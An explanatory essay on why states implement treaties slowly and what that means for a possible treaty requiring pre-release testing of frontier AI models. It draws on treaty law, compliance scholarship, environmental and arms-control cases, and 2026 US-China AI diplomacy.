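# Fast AI development and the slow domestic implementation of treaties

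## What a state must do between signing a treaty and enforcing it

After signing a treaty that regulates what companies do, a state must still accept the treaty as binding, pass the laws it requires and find officials to apply them. This usually takes years, while developers of artificial intelligence (AI) replace their leading models within months. A state could therefore sign an AI treaty, intending to keep it, and still pass its own law too late or find that the treaty describes models nobody builds any more.

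No treaty yet limits frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable at a given date. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no obligation aimed at general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Evidence about compliance therefore has to come from treaties on other subjects and from the first laws and agreements on AI.

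### One duty, followed to the end

Suppose that a group of states agrees on a single duty: test every frontier model before release.

A president, prime minister or foreign minister signs the treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the legal effect of that signature. States may agree that signature alone binds them, but for a duty this burdensome they would probably insist on ratification, the later act by which a state confirms that it agrees to be bound. In the meantime, Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This gives the testing duty little protection. A signatory would plausibly violate Article 18 by passing a law that forbade its developers to hand over models for testing, but probably not by letting an untested model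 go on sale.

Next comes domestic approval, and who gives it depends on the constitution. Chayes and Chayes (1993) explain in *On Compliance* that, in American usage, a "treaty" needs the advice and consent of the Senate, while presidents conclude most other international agreements with authorisation from Congress. In the European Union, the Parliament votes and the Council, where the member governments sit, takes the final decision. The Parliament backed the Framework Convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report on the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. Domestic approval does not add to the state's obligations to other states.

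The government then ratifies, normally by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Ratification is an act addressed to the other states, so a vote in parliament does not count. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates the EU's signature to 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, about twenty months later. A state that has ratified still does not have to test anything. It owes the Article 18 duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this does not take unduly long.

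A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, which no state can bring about alone. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. Eunews reported that it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. A fifth ratification on 15 May, for example, would have brought it into force on 1 September. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. Negotiators who want a treaty to apply sooner can agree to apply it provisionally before it enters into force, which the Vienna Convention permits.

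The testing duty applies in full from that date. Article 26 requires every party to perform a treaty in force "in good faith", which means intending to carry it out and taking real steps to do so. The only general relief is a transition period, if the treaty includes one, during which an obligation does not yet apply to a party in full. Models released before that date fall outside the duty unless the treaty provides otherwise, because under Article 28 a treaty does not apply to acts completed before it binds a state.

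Yet in many countries, the treaty places no duties on companies on that date. The legislature must still pass implementing legislation, the domestic law that makes companies and officials do what the treaty requires. For the testing duty, this law has to define a frontier model, perhaps by a compute threshold (an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations, above which the rule applies). It also has to say who tests the models, against what standard, and who may stop a release. Ministries or agencies then write the detailed regulations.

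After that, the government needs a regulator with a budget, staff who can judge test results, and access to the models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts a domestic regulator, which has legal authority over domestic entities and little beyond, with a treaty body that has the power to inspect across all member states. A country that imports its AI over the internet could therefore have a thorough testing law but few developers to apply it to.

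The last step is the first enforcement action, when the regulator blocks an untested release or fines the company responsible. Until then the law is unproven, even in a capable state. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the controls that nuclear-capable states placed on exports of sensitive technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably greatest.

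A state's obligations under a treaty are complete on the day the treaty enters into force, and none of the later steps changes them. The implementation lag is the time from that day until domestic law and regulators give effect to those obligations.

A careful state can change its law before it ratifies a treaty. When North Macedonia signed the Framework Convention, its government planned a pre-ratification review and a process of bringing national law into line, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The EU already had its AI Act when it ratified. Legislating first will make a state look slow in any table of ratifications, but it avoids the risk of being bound by a duty that the state's law cannot yet carry out. Slow ratification alone is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

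### Why a duty on companies needs a law

Chayes and Chayes contrast treaties that restrict a state's own conduct with treaties that require it to regulate others. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, states promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or underwater. Only states conduct such tests, so even the poorest government can comply by refraining. The second example is a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent from a baseline. States make this promise too, but the emissions come from power stations and cars. To comply, a state needs a decree or statute, then regulations, then what Chayes and Chayes call a "full-blown domestic regime" to enforce them, which takes scientific judgement, administrative skill and money.

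The testing duty resembles the duty to cut sulphur emissions. A promise that a government's own laboratories will not train a certain kind of model would be closer to the test ban, and a head of government could perhaps keep it by issuing an order. But even a state that promises to do something itself may lack the means. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Soviet Union's successor states, many of which may not have had the knowledge or resources to destroy the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had promised to destroy.

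Some constitutions appear to shorten the process. Chayes and Chayes observe that treaties become part of the law of the land in the United States and many other countries. In these systems, which lawyers call monist, a judge may apply a ratified treaty directly, at least where its wording is precise enough to decide a case. In dualist systems, such as the United Kingdom's, a ratified treaty binds the state internationally but does not change anyone's rights or duties at home until the legislature passes a statute.

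The difference between monist and dualist states is smaller than it looks for the testing duty. A judge in a monist country could read "test every frontier model before release" and still not know which models count, what a sufficient test is, or what penalty to impose. American law calls a treaty provision "non-self-executing" if it needs legislation before courts can apply it. Direct effect would help most with clauses that a court can apply as they stand, such as a flat prohibition. A duty that depends on technical standards and a staffed agency needs legislation or regulations nearly everywhere.

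### Uncovered, in breach, or obeying an outdated rule

Delay puts states in quite different legal positions, and arguments about "slow compliance" often run them together.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not bound by it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a legislature can delay ratifying the testing treaty for five years with only a remote possibility of violating Article 18. If that state is home to a leading developer, the developer keeps releasing untested models, and the states that did ratify bear the risk without any legal grounds for complaint.

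A treaty can bind a state before the state has a law to enforce it. The clearest authority on this is the case Belgium brought against Senegal in 2009. When Senegal became a party to the United Nations Convention against Torture on 26 June 1987, it took on an obligation to give its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad, but it did not pass the necessary law until 2007. Victims filed complaints in Dakar against Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who had lived there since his overthrow in 1990. In 2000 and 2001 Senegal's courts ruled that they could not hear the case without such a law.

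The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, ruled for Belgium on the main points. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012*, a state must implement a duty of this kind as soon as the convention binds it. Senegal had repeatedly affirmed its intention to comply, and it pleaded that it could not pay for the trial alone and had referred the matter to the African Union. The judges accepted none of this as an excuse for the delay. They relied on Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, under which a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. They held that this rule reflects customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the Vienna Convention. Missing statutes and divided parliaments are matters of internal law, so they do not excuse a failure to perform.

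This ruling should be applied to AI with some caution. The judges found Senegal in breach for failing to investigate Habré and submit his case for prosecution, which the missing law had delayed. They did not rule that the late statute was itself a breach, because Senegal had passed it before Belgium filed suit and no dispute on the point remained. A United Nations committee had found that breach in 2006. The torture convention also requires an immediate inquiry, and seven years passed between the first complaint and the new law. Judges might be more patient with a state that was eighteen months late in setting up a model-testing agency. But the summary does not support the idea that trying hard is a defence when a duty is already due.

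Diplomats are more forgiving of non-compliance than judges are. Chayes and Chayes argue that a state acting in good faith has something like a defence when its non-compliance results from unclear treaty wording, weak capacity or the time that social change takes. If the defence succeeds, they argue, the conduct is strictly speaking not a violation. This is the core of the managerial account, according to which most non-compliance has such causes and help and consultation are better responses than punishment.

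A state can implement a treaty on time and comply with it, yet fail to solve the problem because the treaty's rules are out of date. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) defines implementation as the adoption of domestic rules meant to bring about compliance, compliance as behaviour that matches the rule, and effectiveness as whether the underlying problem gets better. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, if the testing treaty defined a frontier model by a compute threshold, and developers learned to build equally capable models below it, every party could test every model the treaty covers while the most dangerous ones were released untested. The rule lag is the time by which a treaty's rules trail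 the technology they govern.

Shortening the rule lag can prolong the implementation lag. Parties can update the rules by amending the treaty, but a formal amendment goes through the same ratification process as the original, and under Article 40 it does not bind a party that declines to join it. Each amendment that takes effect may require new domestic law, which restarts the implementation lag. Frequent amendments could leave even a conscientious state always one version behind and technically in breach, whereas under an unchanged treaty it would have complied with ineffective rules.

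### Duties of result and duties of effort

How much a delay matters also depends on what the state promised. A promise to "test every frontier model before release" is a duty of result. Once it binds, every untested release within its scope is a breach, whatever stage the bill has reached in parliament. The 30 percent sulphur cut is also a duty of result, but its drafters gave states years to reach the figure.

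A duty of effort requires a state to take suitable steps. Under the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, parties had to cooperate on research and policy only "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". If the testing duty were written that way, each state would have to take the measures it reasonably could to have frontier models tested. A government with a bill in committee and a regulator hiring staff would be complying, and delay would become a breach only when it showed that the government was not making a real effort. Breaches would be hard to prove, however, and models might go untested for years while every party complied.

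Drafters can also choose an obligation that falls between these. Members of the International Labour Organization agreed in 1921 only to bring its draft conventions before whichever national authority could legislate on them. A government can do that on time even if its parliament then rejects the convention. Chayes and Chayes similarly suggest that a state may count as compliant with a regulatory treaty once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, and that it is fair to hold the state accountable for those steps.

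Wording that requires only best efforts does not let a state delay, however. In the Habré case, Belgium called the duty to investigate procedural, while Senegal called it an obligation of result and claimed to have met it. The ICJ let the state choose how to investigate but required it to act as soon as it had identified the suspect on its territory. The Convention against Torture set no deadline for submitting the case for prosecution, but the court required this within a "reasonable time" compatible with the convention's object and purpose. By the same reasoning, a state that owed only its best efforts to test AI models would still have to begin promptly, and a court could consider that the models are on sale for less than a year when deciding what is reasonable.

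## Whether late states are unable or unwilling to comply

A court can find a late state in breach whatever the reason for its lateness, as happened to Senegal. The other parties need to know the reason, because it affects how they should respond. If a government has missed the date for testing AI models because it cannot hire qualified testers, the other parties could lend it some. If it is late because its companies profit from selling untested models, lending experts will achieve little, and the states that legislated on time are bearing a cost that a competitor avoids. The same question of whether a state is unable or unwilling to act arises about delay before ratification, which researchers have studied separately.

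### Why states that mean to comply may be late

In their managerial account, Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can verify this, and ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite assumption, that states comply only when it suits them, is equally impossible to prove, and they choose their own because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

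Chayes and Chayes give reasons for finding it plausible that states generally intend to comply with their treaties. Governments have little time for decisions, so officials usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. A state can also refuse a treaty that goes against its interests, and years of negotiation usually move the text towards terms the parties can accept. If violations are nevertheless widespread, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain was a poor one.

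Chayes and Chayes then name three common causes of non-compliance that involve no decision to cheat. One is unclear wording. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes settle a dispute with a formula that each side can read in its own way. Adding detail creates loopholes and rules that only a few experts understand. In the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, it set up a legal unit to check each test against the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously but kept them secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI treaty would leave similar room for honest disagreement, for example over whether a developer has "released" a new model by giving it to fifty business customers.

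Some states are also late because they lack capacity. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its parties to report how much of these chemicals they consumed each year. Four years after it was signed, only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

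The last cause is time, which Chayes and Chayes call the "temporal dimension". They argue in part that the social and economic changes regulatory treaties demand take years. A check on any one date can therefore mislead, since a state halfway through a change may look the same as one that has stopped trying. Chayes and Chayes think a transition will be necessary whether or not the treaty provides for one. Human rights treaties are their extreme case. Some governments joined these with no serious intention of complying, but even committed parties expected the treaties to start a process that might take a very long time.

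A treaty that lasts has to adapt to new conditions by adopting new rules, and governments and companies need time to respond to them. Parties to a series of agreements are therefore always adjusting to new requirements. For example, the START agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union spread its cuts in nuclear arsenals over seven years, in phases of three, two and two. Its negotiators expected to have agreed on further cuts by the end of that period.

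The second half of this argument is particularly relevant to AI, where frequent amendments could keep a conscientious state one version behind. If the parties to the testing treaty revised their test standards every year, and each government needed eighteen months to write a revision into its regulations, every government would still be working on one revision when the next arrived. Transition periods help with the first half, because a state has to catch up only once. They help much less when the rules keep changing, unless the parties leave enough time between revisions for the slowest important state to catch up.

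Chayes and Chayes recommend two remedies. The first is to write the transition into the treaty, as drafters did from the International Monetary Fund's agreement of 1945 to the Montreal Protocol. The second is to begin with modest duties and raise them as experience grows. The ozone treaties raised their duties quickly by diplomatic standards. In 1985 states agreed only to cooperate, in 1987 they promised to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by that year. The equivalent for AI might be a duty to notify other states of large training runs, followed by a duty to test models and later by limits on what developers may release. But if this took five years, as it did for ozone, developers would replace their leading models many times before the serious duties began.

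Chayes and Chayes also argue that the acceptable level of compliance depends on how heavily the parties rely on each other's performance, so treaties that affect national security should demand strict compliance. Experience partly supports this. In the 1970s American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Yet the United States never seriously considered leaving the ABM treaty over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which stood hundreds of kilometres from the border although the treaty required such radars to be on the periphery. Chayes and Chayes explain that the radar did not threaten the basic bargain, under which neither side would deploy missile defences.

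An AI treaty might tolerate long delays or almost none, depending on why states joined it. If they feared that a rival's model could disable their power grids, even the managerial account implies that they should tolerate very little delay. A late annual report would matter much less than the release of one untested model, which might be what the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Why high compliance may only mean easy treaties

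Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties under little enforcement, but they object to the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare it to the conclusion of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She attends concerts there and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, hears about as few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. Her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken all the time. A high rate of compliance therefore does not show that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, because they may sign only those that need none.

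Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes how little effort compliance can take. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states to remain without nuclear weapons. Several states of the former Soviet Union fully met environmental targets because their economies had collapsed.

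Downs and colleagues separate easy treaties from demanding ones by their "depth", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that obliged developers to run the tests they already run would be shallow, however long its text. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so any estimate of depth has to start from the situation at signature or from the trend before it. Downs and colleagues concede that both estimates are crude.

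Their model of why depth matters uses two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. The treaty holds only because of the threat that both sides will return to high tariffs for a number of periods after a violation.

The condition for this threat to work can be written in one line. Let G be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and C what it loses in each period without the treaty. The model discounts the future at 5 percent a period, so a loss one period away counts for 0.95 of its value. A punishment that lasts T periods deters cheating if

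G ≤ C × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

The bracket comes to about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for one that never ends. G and C both rise with the size of the agreed cut, but G rises faster. In Downs and colleagues' example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods, and even endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent. Both states would benefit from a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

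These percentages depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so they don't show how deep a real treaty can be. The general finding that deeper treaties need heavier punishment does carry over to real treaties, but only where states are tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if most regulatory treaties are really about coordination, like an agreement on which side of the road to drive.

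The model can also be used to estimate how much patience weakens deterrence, though Downs and colleagues do not use it for this. If the other parties accept a cheating state's excuses for one period before they respond, endless punishment deters any state whose gain from cheating, G, is up to 19 times C. The limit falls to about 9 times C if they wait two periods and about 4.4 times C if they wait four, because the state gains from cheating for longer and the later punishment deters it less. Treating every delay as innocent therefore reduces the depth of treaty that states can sustain. A transition period that every party uses does not have this effect, because no party gains an advantage over the others while it lasts.

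### Cases on both sides

Downs and colleagues predict that deep treaties without enforcement will be rare, and find that most arms control agreements fit this prediction. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood. The second allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. START was deeper, cutting delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, but the Soviet political system that provides the baseline for measuring its depth was disappearing at the time.

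They read the Montreal Protocol, which Chayes and Chayes hold up as a model of gradual tightening, quite differently. They cite economists who concluded that it wrote down reductions polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. Both readings fit the same fall in emissions. Counting compliant states cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what would have happened without the treaty.

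Trade is a better test because its rules grew stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could veto the panel's report, and the members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where reports take effect unless every member rejects them and retaliation follows automatically if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation. They would have had little reason to add these rules if they had expected only honest mistakes.

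The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, offers a clear case of deliberate breach. It allowed the conversion of battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so unclear wording may explain part of the dispute over Japan's building on its Pacific islands, but it cannot explain the *Atago*'s excess size. Nor can lack of capacity, since a smaller ship would not have been harder to build. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

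Oil tankers complied better with pollution rules once enforcement became practical. From 1954 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit by a factor of at least three and sometimes thirty. In 1978 the parties instead began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Inspectors can see whether a ship has these tanks, and ports can detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Tanker owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Better information also helped, which fits the managerial account, but Downs and colleagues doubt that it would have been enough without the detentions.

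Downs and colleagues chose these counterexamples to make a point and do not claim that they are typical. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Their evidence shows that some states break treaties on purpose when they have something to gain, but not how often this is why a state is late.

### A test on European air pollution

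The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol allows a more systematic check. It gave each European party ceilings for four air pollutants to meet by 2010, so anyone with the emissions figures can calculate which parties complied and by how much. Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions, for example, were 83 percent above its ceiling in 1999 and still 23.4 percent above it in 2010.

A test published in 2018 examined whether ambiguity, limited capacity or lack of time, the three managerial causes, explained why states fell short of their targets under the protocol. The protocol's language was clear, and the parties had not disagreed about what it meant. Regressions compared how far states met their targets with their income per head and their World Bank governance ratings. States with higher incomes or better governance did not comply more. The parties had also had enough time to comply, and unexpected developments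 accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

Norway is a capable state that missed a clear target. Kokkvoll Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, found that Norway, once a frontrunner in cutting air pollution, missed its ceiling for nitrogen oxides by a wide margin, and that there was little evidence for the managerial explanations. Norway's conduct did not fit the enforcement account either, because the government taxed these emissions even though the protocol threatened no penalty for missing the deadline. The tax was imposed in 2007, too late to meet it.

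Norwegian officials had known for years that the country was heading for a breach. An official study in 1999 estimated that complying would cost only 200 to 300 million kroner a year. Officials proposed a tax several times, and ministers rejected it. In 2003 Norway sped up the licensing of oil and gas production, which emits large amounts of nitrogen oxides. A former top civil servant at the environment ministry blamed the influence of economic interests that had support at the top of government. The ministry wanted to comply, and perhaps the ministers did too, but the ministers wanted oil revenue more. Neither "unable" nor "unwilling" describes Norway well, because it had some will to comply but kept putting other goals first.

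Evidence from one protocol cannot show whether late states are generally unable or unwilling to comply. Two of the three results reflect features of the Gothenburg Protocol itself. Its targets were clear numbers and its deadline was eleven years away, so ambiguity and lack of time were unlikely to cause problems. They would be much more likely to do so under a treaty with a vague definition of "frontier model" and a one-year deadline.

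The result on capacity applies more widely. In regressions on 176 national targets from the Gothenburg Protocol and four earlier European protocols on air pollution, states with more capacity did slightly worse, even after controlling for how ambitious each target was. But most of these states have middling or high capacity by world standards, so the data cannot show what happens where a government lacks basic means. Income per head and general ratings of government are also poor measures of whether a state employs anyone who can do a particular technical job, such as evaluating a frontier model.

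### What the two accounts imply for AI

A shortage of experts is a believable reason for implementing an AI treaty late. Few people can judge whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the companies a regulator would have to inspect are trying to hire them too. A new agency also needs computing power, secure premises and legal access to the models. Even a government that is willing to comply could take two years to get all this.

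The motive for being late is just as believable. If a state is home to one of a few leading developers, each month without a testing law lets that developer sell new models without waiting for a test, while its competitors in punctual states have to wait. The government can cause this delay without deciding to cheat. It can schedule the bill after the budget, hold another consultation and leave the agency without a head, and each step will look normal. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow some when domestic pressure is strong. Leaders negotiating on AI might want a long transition period for the same reason.

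Both pressures fall mainly on the few states that have leading developers. A country with none could comply with the testing duty without doing anything, as many states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A hundred such countries could make the compliance rate high whether or not the treaty worked. A sound assessment would look at the few states where frontier models are built.

A treaty's depth also helps in judging why a state is late. If the treaty asks only for tests that developers already run, a state gains almost nothing from being late, so incompetence or a crowded legislative calendar is the likelier explanation. If it requires developers to hold back a finished model for months, the state gains a lot from being late, and it is harder to presume the delay is innocent. The parties could sensibly be patient with late states under the first kind of treaty and suspicious under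 the second. But the second kind also needs new institutions, so honest delays will be longer there too.

### Conduct that separates inability from choice

A state's intentions are hard to observe, and a state that is stalling will say it is having difficulty complying. Hale (2016) points out that states' actions are often technical, remote or shielded by sovereignty, and that governments have strategic reasons to misrepresent them. Raustiala cites evidence that the Soviet Union, which had appeared to respect whaling quotas, had systematically falsified its catch figures. Other parties therefore need signs that a stalling government would find hard to fake.

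A government's record before signature can help show whether it was unable or unwilling to comply on time. In *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a Virginia Tech study, practitioners overwhelmingly linked noncompliance to too little early consultation between government departments, particularly during the negotiations. A government that asked its future regulator how long the work would take, was told two years, and negotiated a two-year transition has behaved as a sincere but slow state would. If it never asked, it may only have been careless. If it knew the work would take two years, accepted a six-month deadline and took two years anyway, the other parties have reason to think it planned to be late.

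The speed of comparable work is harder to disguise. A state that cannot pass a testing law, but in the same period passes complicated legislation to subsidise data centres or sets up an office to buy AI for its armed forces, has legislative time and technical staff but has used them for other things. In Norway, similarly, emission controls were delayed while oil licensing got faster. A fair comparison has to allow for a subsidy being easier to write than a safety standard, but a gap of several years would be difficult to explain by that alone.

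Outsiders can probably learn the most from whether a government takes the steps that need hardly any capacity. A government without a single qualified tester can still publish a draft bill, appoint the head of the agency or require developers to notify it before they release a model. Where the law gives it the power, it can also forbid releases until testing is possible. These steps would be easy for a government that only lacked experts, but one that wanted its companies to keep selling would have reason to avoid them. A shortage of specialists therefore cannot explain why a government has taken none of them for a year.

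Other states can also gather evidence by offering help. A government that lacks expertise should be glad to borrow testers or adopt another country's test methods. Refusal does not prove that it is unwilling to comply, since it may have good security reasons to keep foreigners away from its most capable models. So the offer should include help that exposes no secrets, such as training for its staff or funding for its agency. If the state refuses that too, its claim that it is unable to comply is much weaker.

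Market pressure can show whether a late state is unable or unwilling to comply. If the other parties announce that models from late states cannot be sold in their markets, and a law that had been stuck for two years passes in ten weeks, lack of capacity was not what held it up. A state that is unable to comply will stay late and become poorer. This makes the test cruel, because it punishes struggling states in order to expose unwilling ones. It would make sense to offer help first and to restrict market access only for states that have refused help.

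A struggling state has reason to report its delay early, with a schedule others can check, because it wants help and patience. A stalling state benefits from saying little until others notice. Early reports are most useful when outsiders can verify them, and Hale argues that governments can signal credibly with information that international organisations produce or vet. A treaty secretariat could publish each party's schedule and record which dates it met. After two or three missed dates, the pattern of delay would matter more than the party's explanations.

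None of these signs would work perfectly on a state like Norway, which did much of the preparatory work honestly and then declined to act on it. Its environment officials would have reported candidly, accepted help and drafted the necessary law well. Only the ministers' repeated refusals, together with their support for the oil industry, showed that the inaction was deliberate. For an AI treaty, outsiders would have to watch the cabinet and the finance ministry at least as closely as the testing agency, because the agency's staff may be entirely sincere. Capacity also depends partly on choice. If a government leaves its testing agency unfunded for three years, its claim that the agency cannot cope will eventually be true.

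## The case that treaties are too slow for frontier AI

Some lawyers and policy advisers doubt that a binding treaty on frontier AI would be worth making. They think treaties suit problems that change slowly, and that an AI treaty would be out of date before most of its parties had begun to apply it.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he co-edited. He argued that the gap exists because lawmakers tend to write rules as though the technology will stay the same, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those rules have been getting slower.

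Marchant focused mainly on domestic law, but a treaty has the same weaknesses and is harder to change, since each party can refuse an amendment. In *Jurisprudential Space Junk* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared treaties that remain in force after technology has made them obsolete to dead satellites still in orbit.

A treaty can work despite slow procedures if its subject stays the same. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is the same event now as it was in 1963, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty's prohibition still covers it. The pollutants in the Gothenburg Protocol were the same substances in 2010 as in 1999, so its ceilings were still meaningful after the eleven-year wait.

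Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to define models that nobody has built yet. If they described today's models precisely, with a compute threshold and a list of tests, developers would be building different models by the time the treaty became binding. General wording would avoid this problem but invite disputes over its meaning. Longer negotiations would not help, because the models would keep changing during the talks.

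Some who make this argument also claim that an outdated treaty is worse than none, because regulators would assign their few qualified testers to the wrong models and governments could answer public worry by pointing to their perfect compliance. This claim is weaker than the main argument, because an outdated testing treaty would still leave agencies with trained staff and a legal right to inspect the companies, and a government could use both for the next rule.

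The same scholarship also contains a reply. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI and international law, argues that regulators should respond to changes in how people use a technology, and in the resulting harm, more than to changes in the technology itself. A new model every few months may change which tests are useful without changing the reason for testing. So the pacing problem is a strong argument against putting technical definitions into a treaty, but a weaker one against a simple duty such as notifying other governments of a serious incident.

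### The UN's talks on cyber security

*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express article by a defence and technology policy adviser, argues against a single AI treaty by citing the UN's attempt to agree on rules for cyberspace, where technology also changes quickly. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace. Its 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online.

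The next round of talks, in 2016 and 2017, broke down over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over the work, and its decisions are also non-binding. If talks on AI opened in 2026 and moved at the speed of the first round, they would produce voluntary norms in 2037.

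The comparison is weaker evidence about treaties than it seems. The experts were not drafting a treaty and had to report by consensus, so their pace shows how slowly rivals reach consensus. Their talks broke down in 2017 over a disagreement about substance, which a faster procedure would not have settled. States reaffirmed the norms six years after writing them, which suggests that general rules of conduct can outlast several generations of the technology.

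The columnist also accepts binding rules, but he would replace the single treaty with several measures: national law where frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing, mandatory cross-border incident reports and a scientific panel. For the most capable systems he would add inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States would probably need a treaty to create such inspections, though it could be a narrow one.

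### Too slow, or unwanted?

The American government also opposes a global treaty on AI, but its reasons are sovereignty and the American lead in the technology. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that month, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

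One way to separate these objections from the pacing problem is to ask whether the objector would accept the same duties if they took effect tomorrow. Someone who thinks treaties are too slow should say yes, but someone who objects to foreign control or to giving up a lead should say no, and might like a fast treaty even less than a slow one.

In practice the objections overlap, because a government that does not want a treaty can slow the talks. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have a motive to do so. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. China's declared position is more open than America's. Its UN ambassador called for a consensus-based global framework "at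 an early date", but China has offered few details by which to judge its position.

The worry that a treaty would give up the American lead is also hard to reconcile with the pacing argument. If the lead is one or two years and a treaty takes longer than that to apply, nobody can know when it is signed whether it will restrain a leader or protect a state that has fallen behind. A government that took the pacing problem seriously would have less reason to fear that a treaty would hold it back.

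### The US-China channel

People who think treaties are too slow would rely on instruments that need no ratification. The most important is the arrangement between the United States and China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promises it "in" November.

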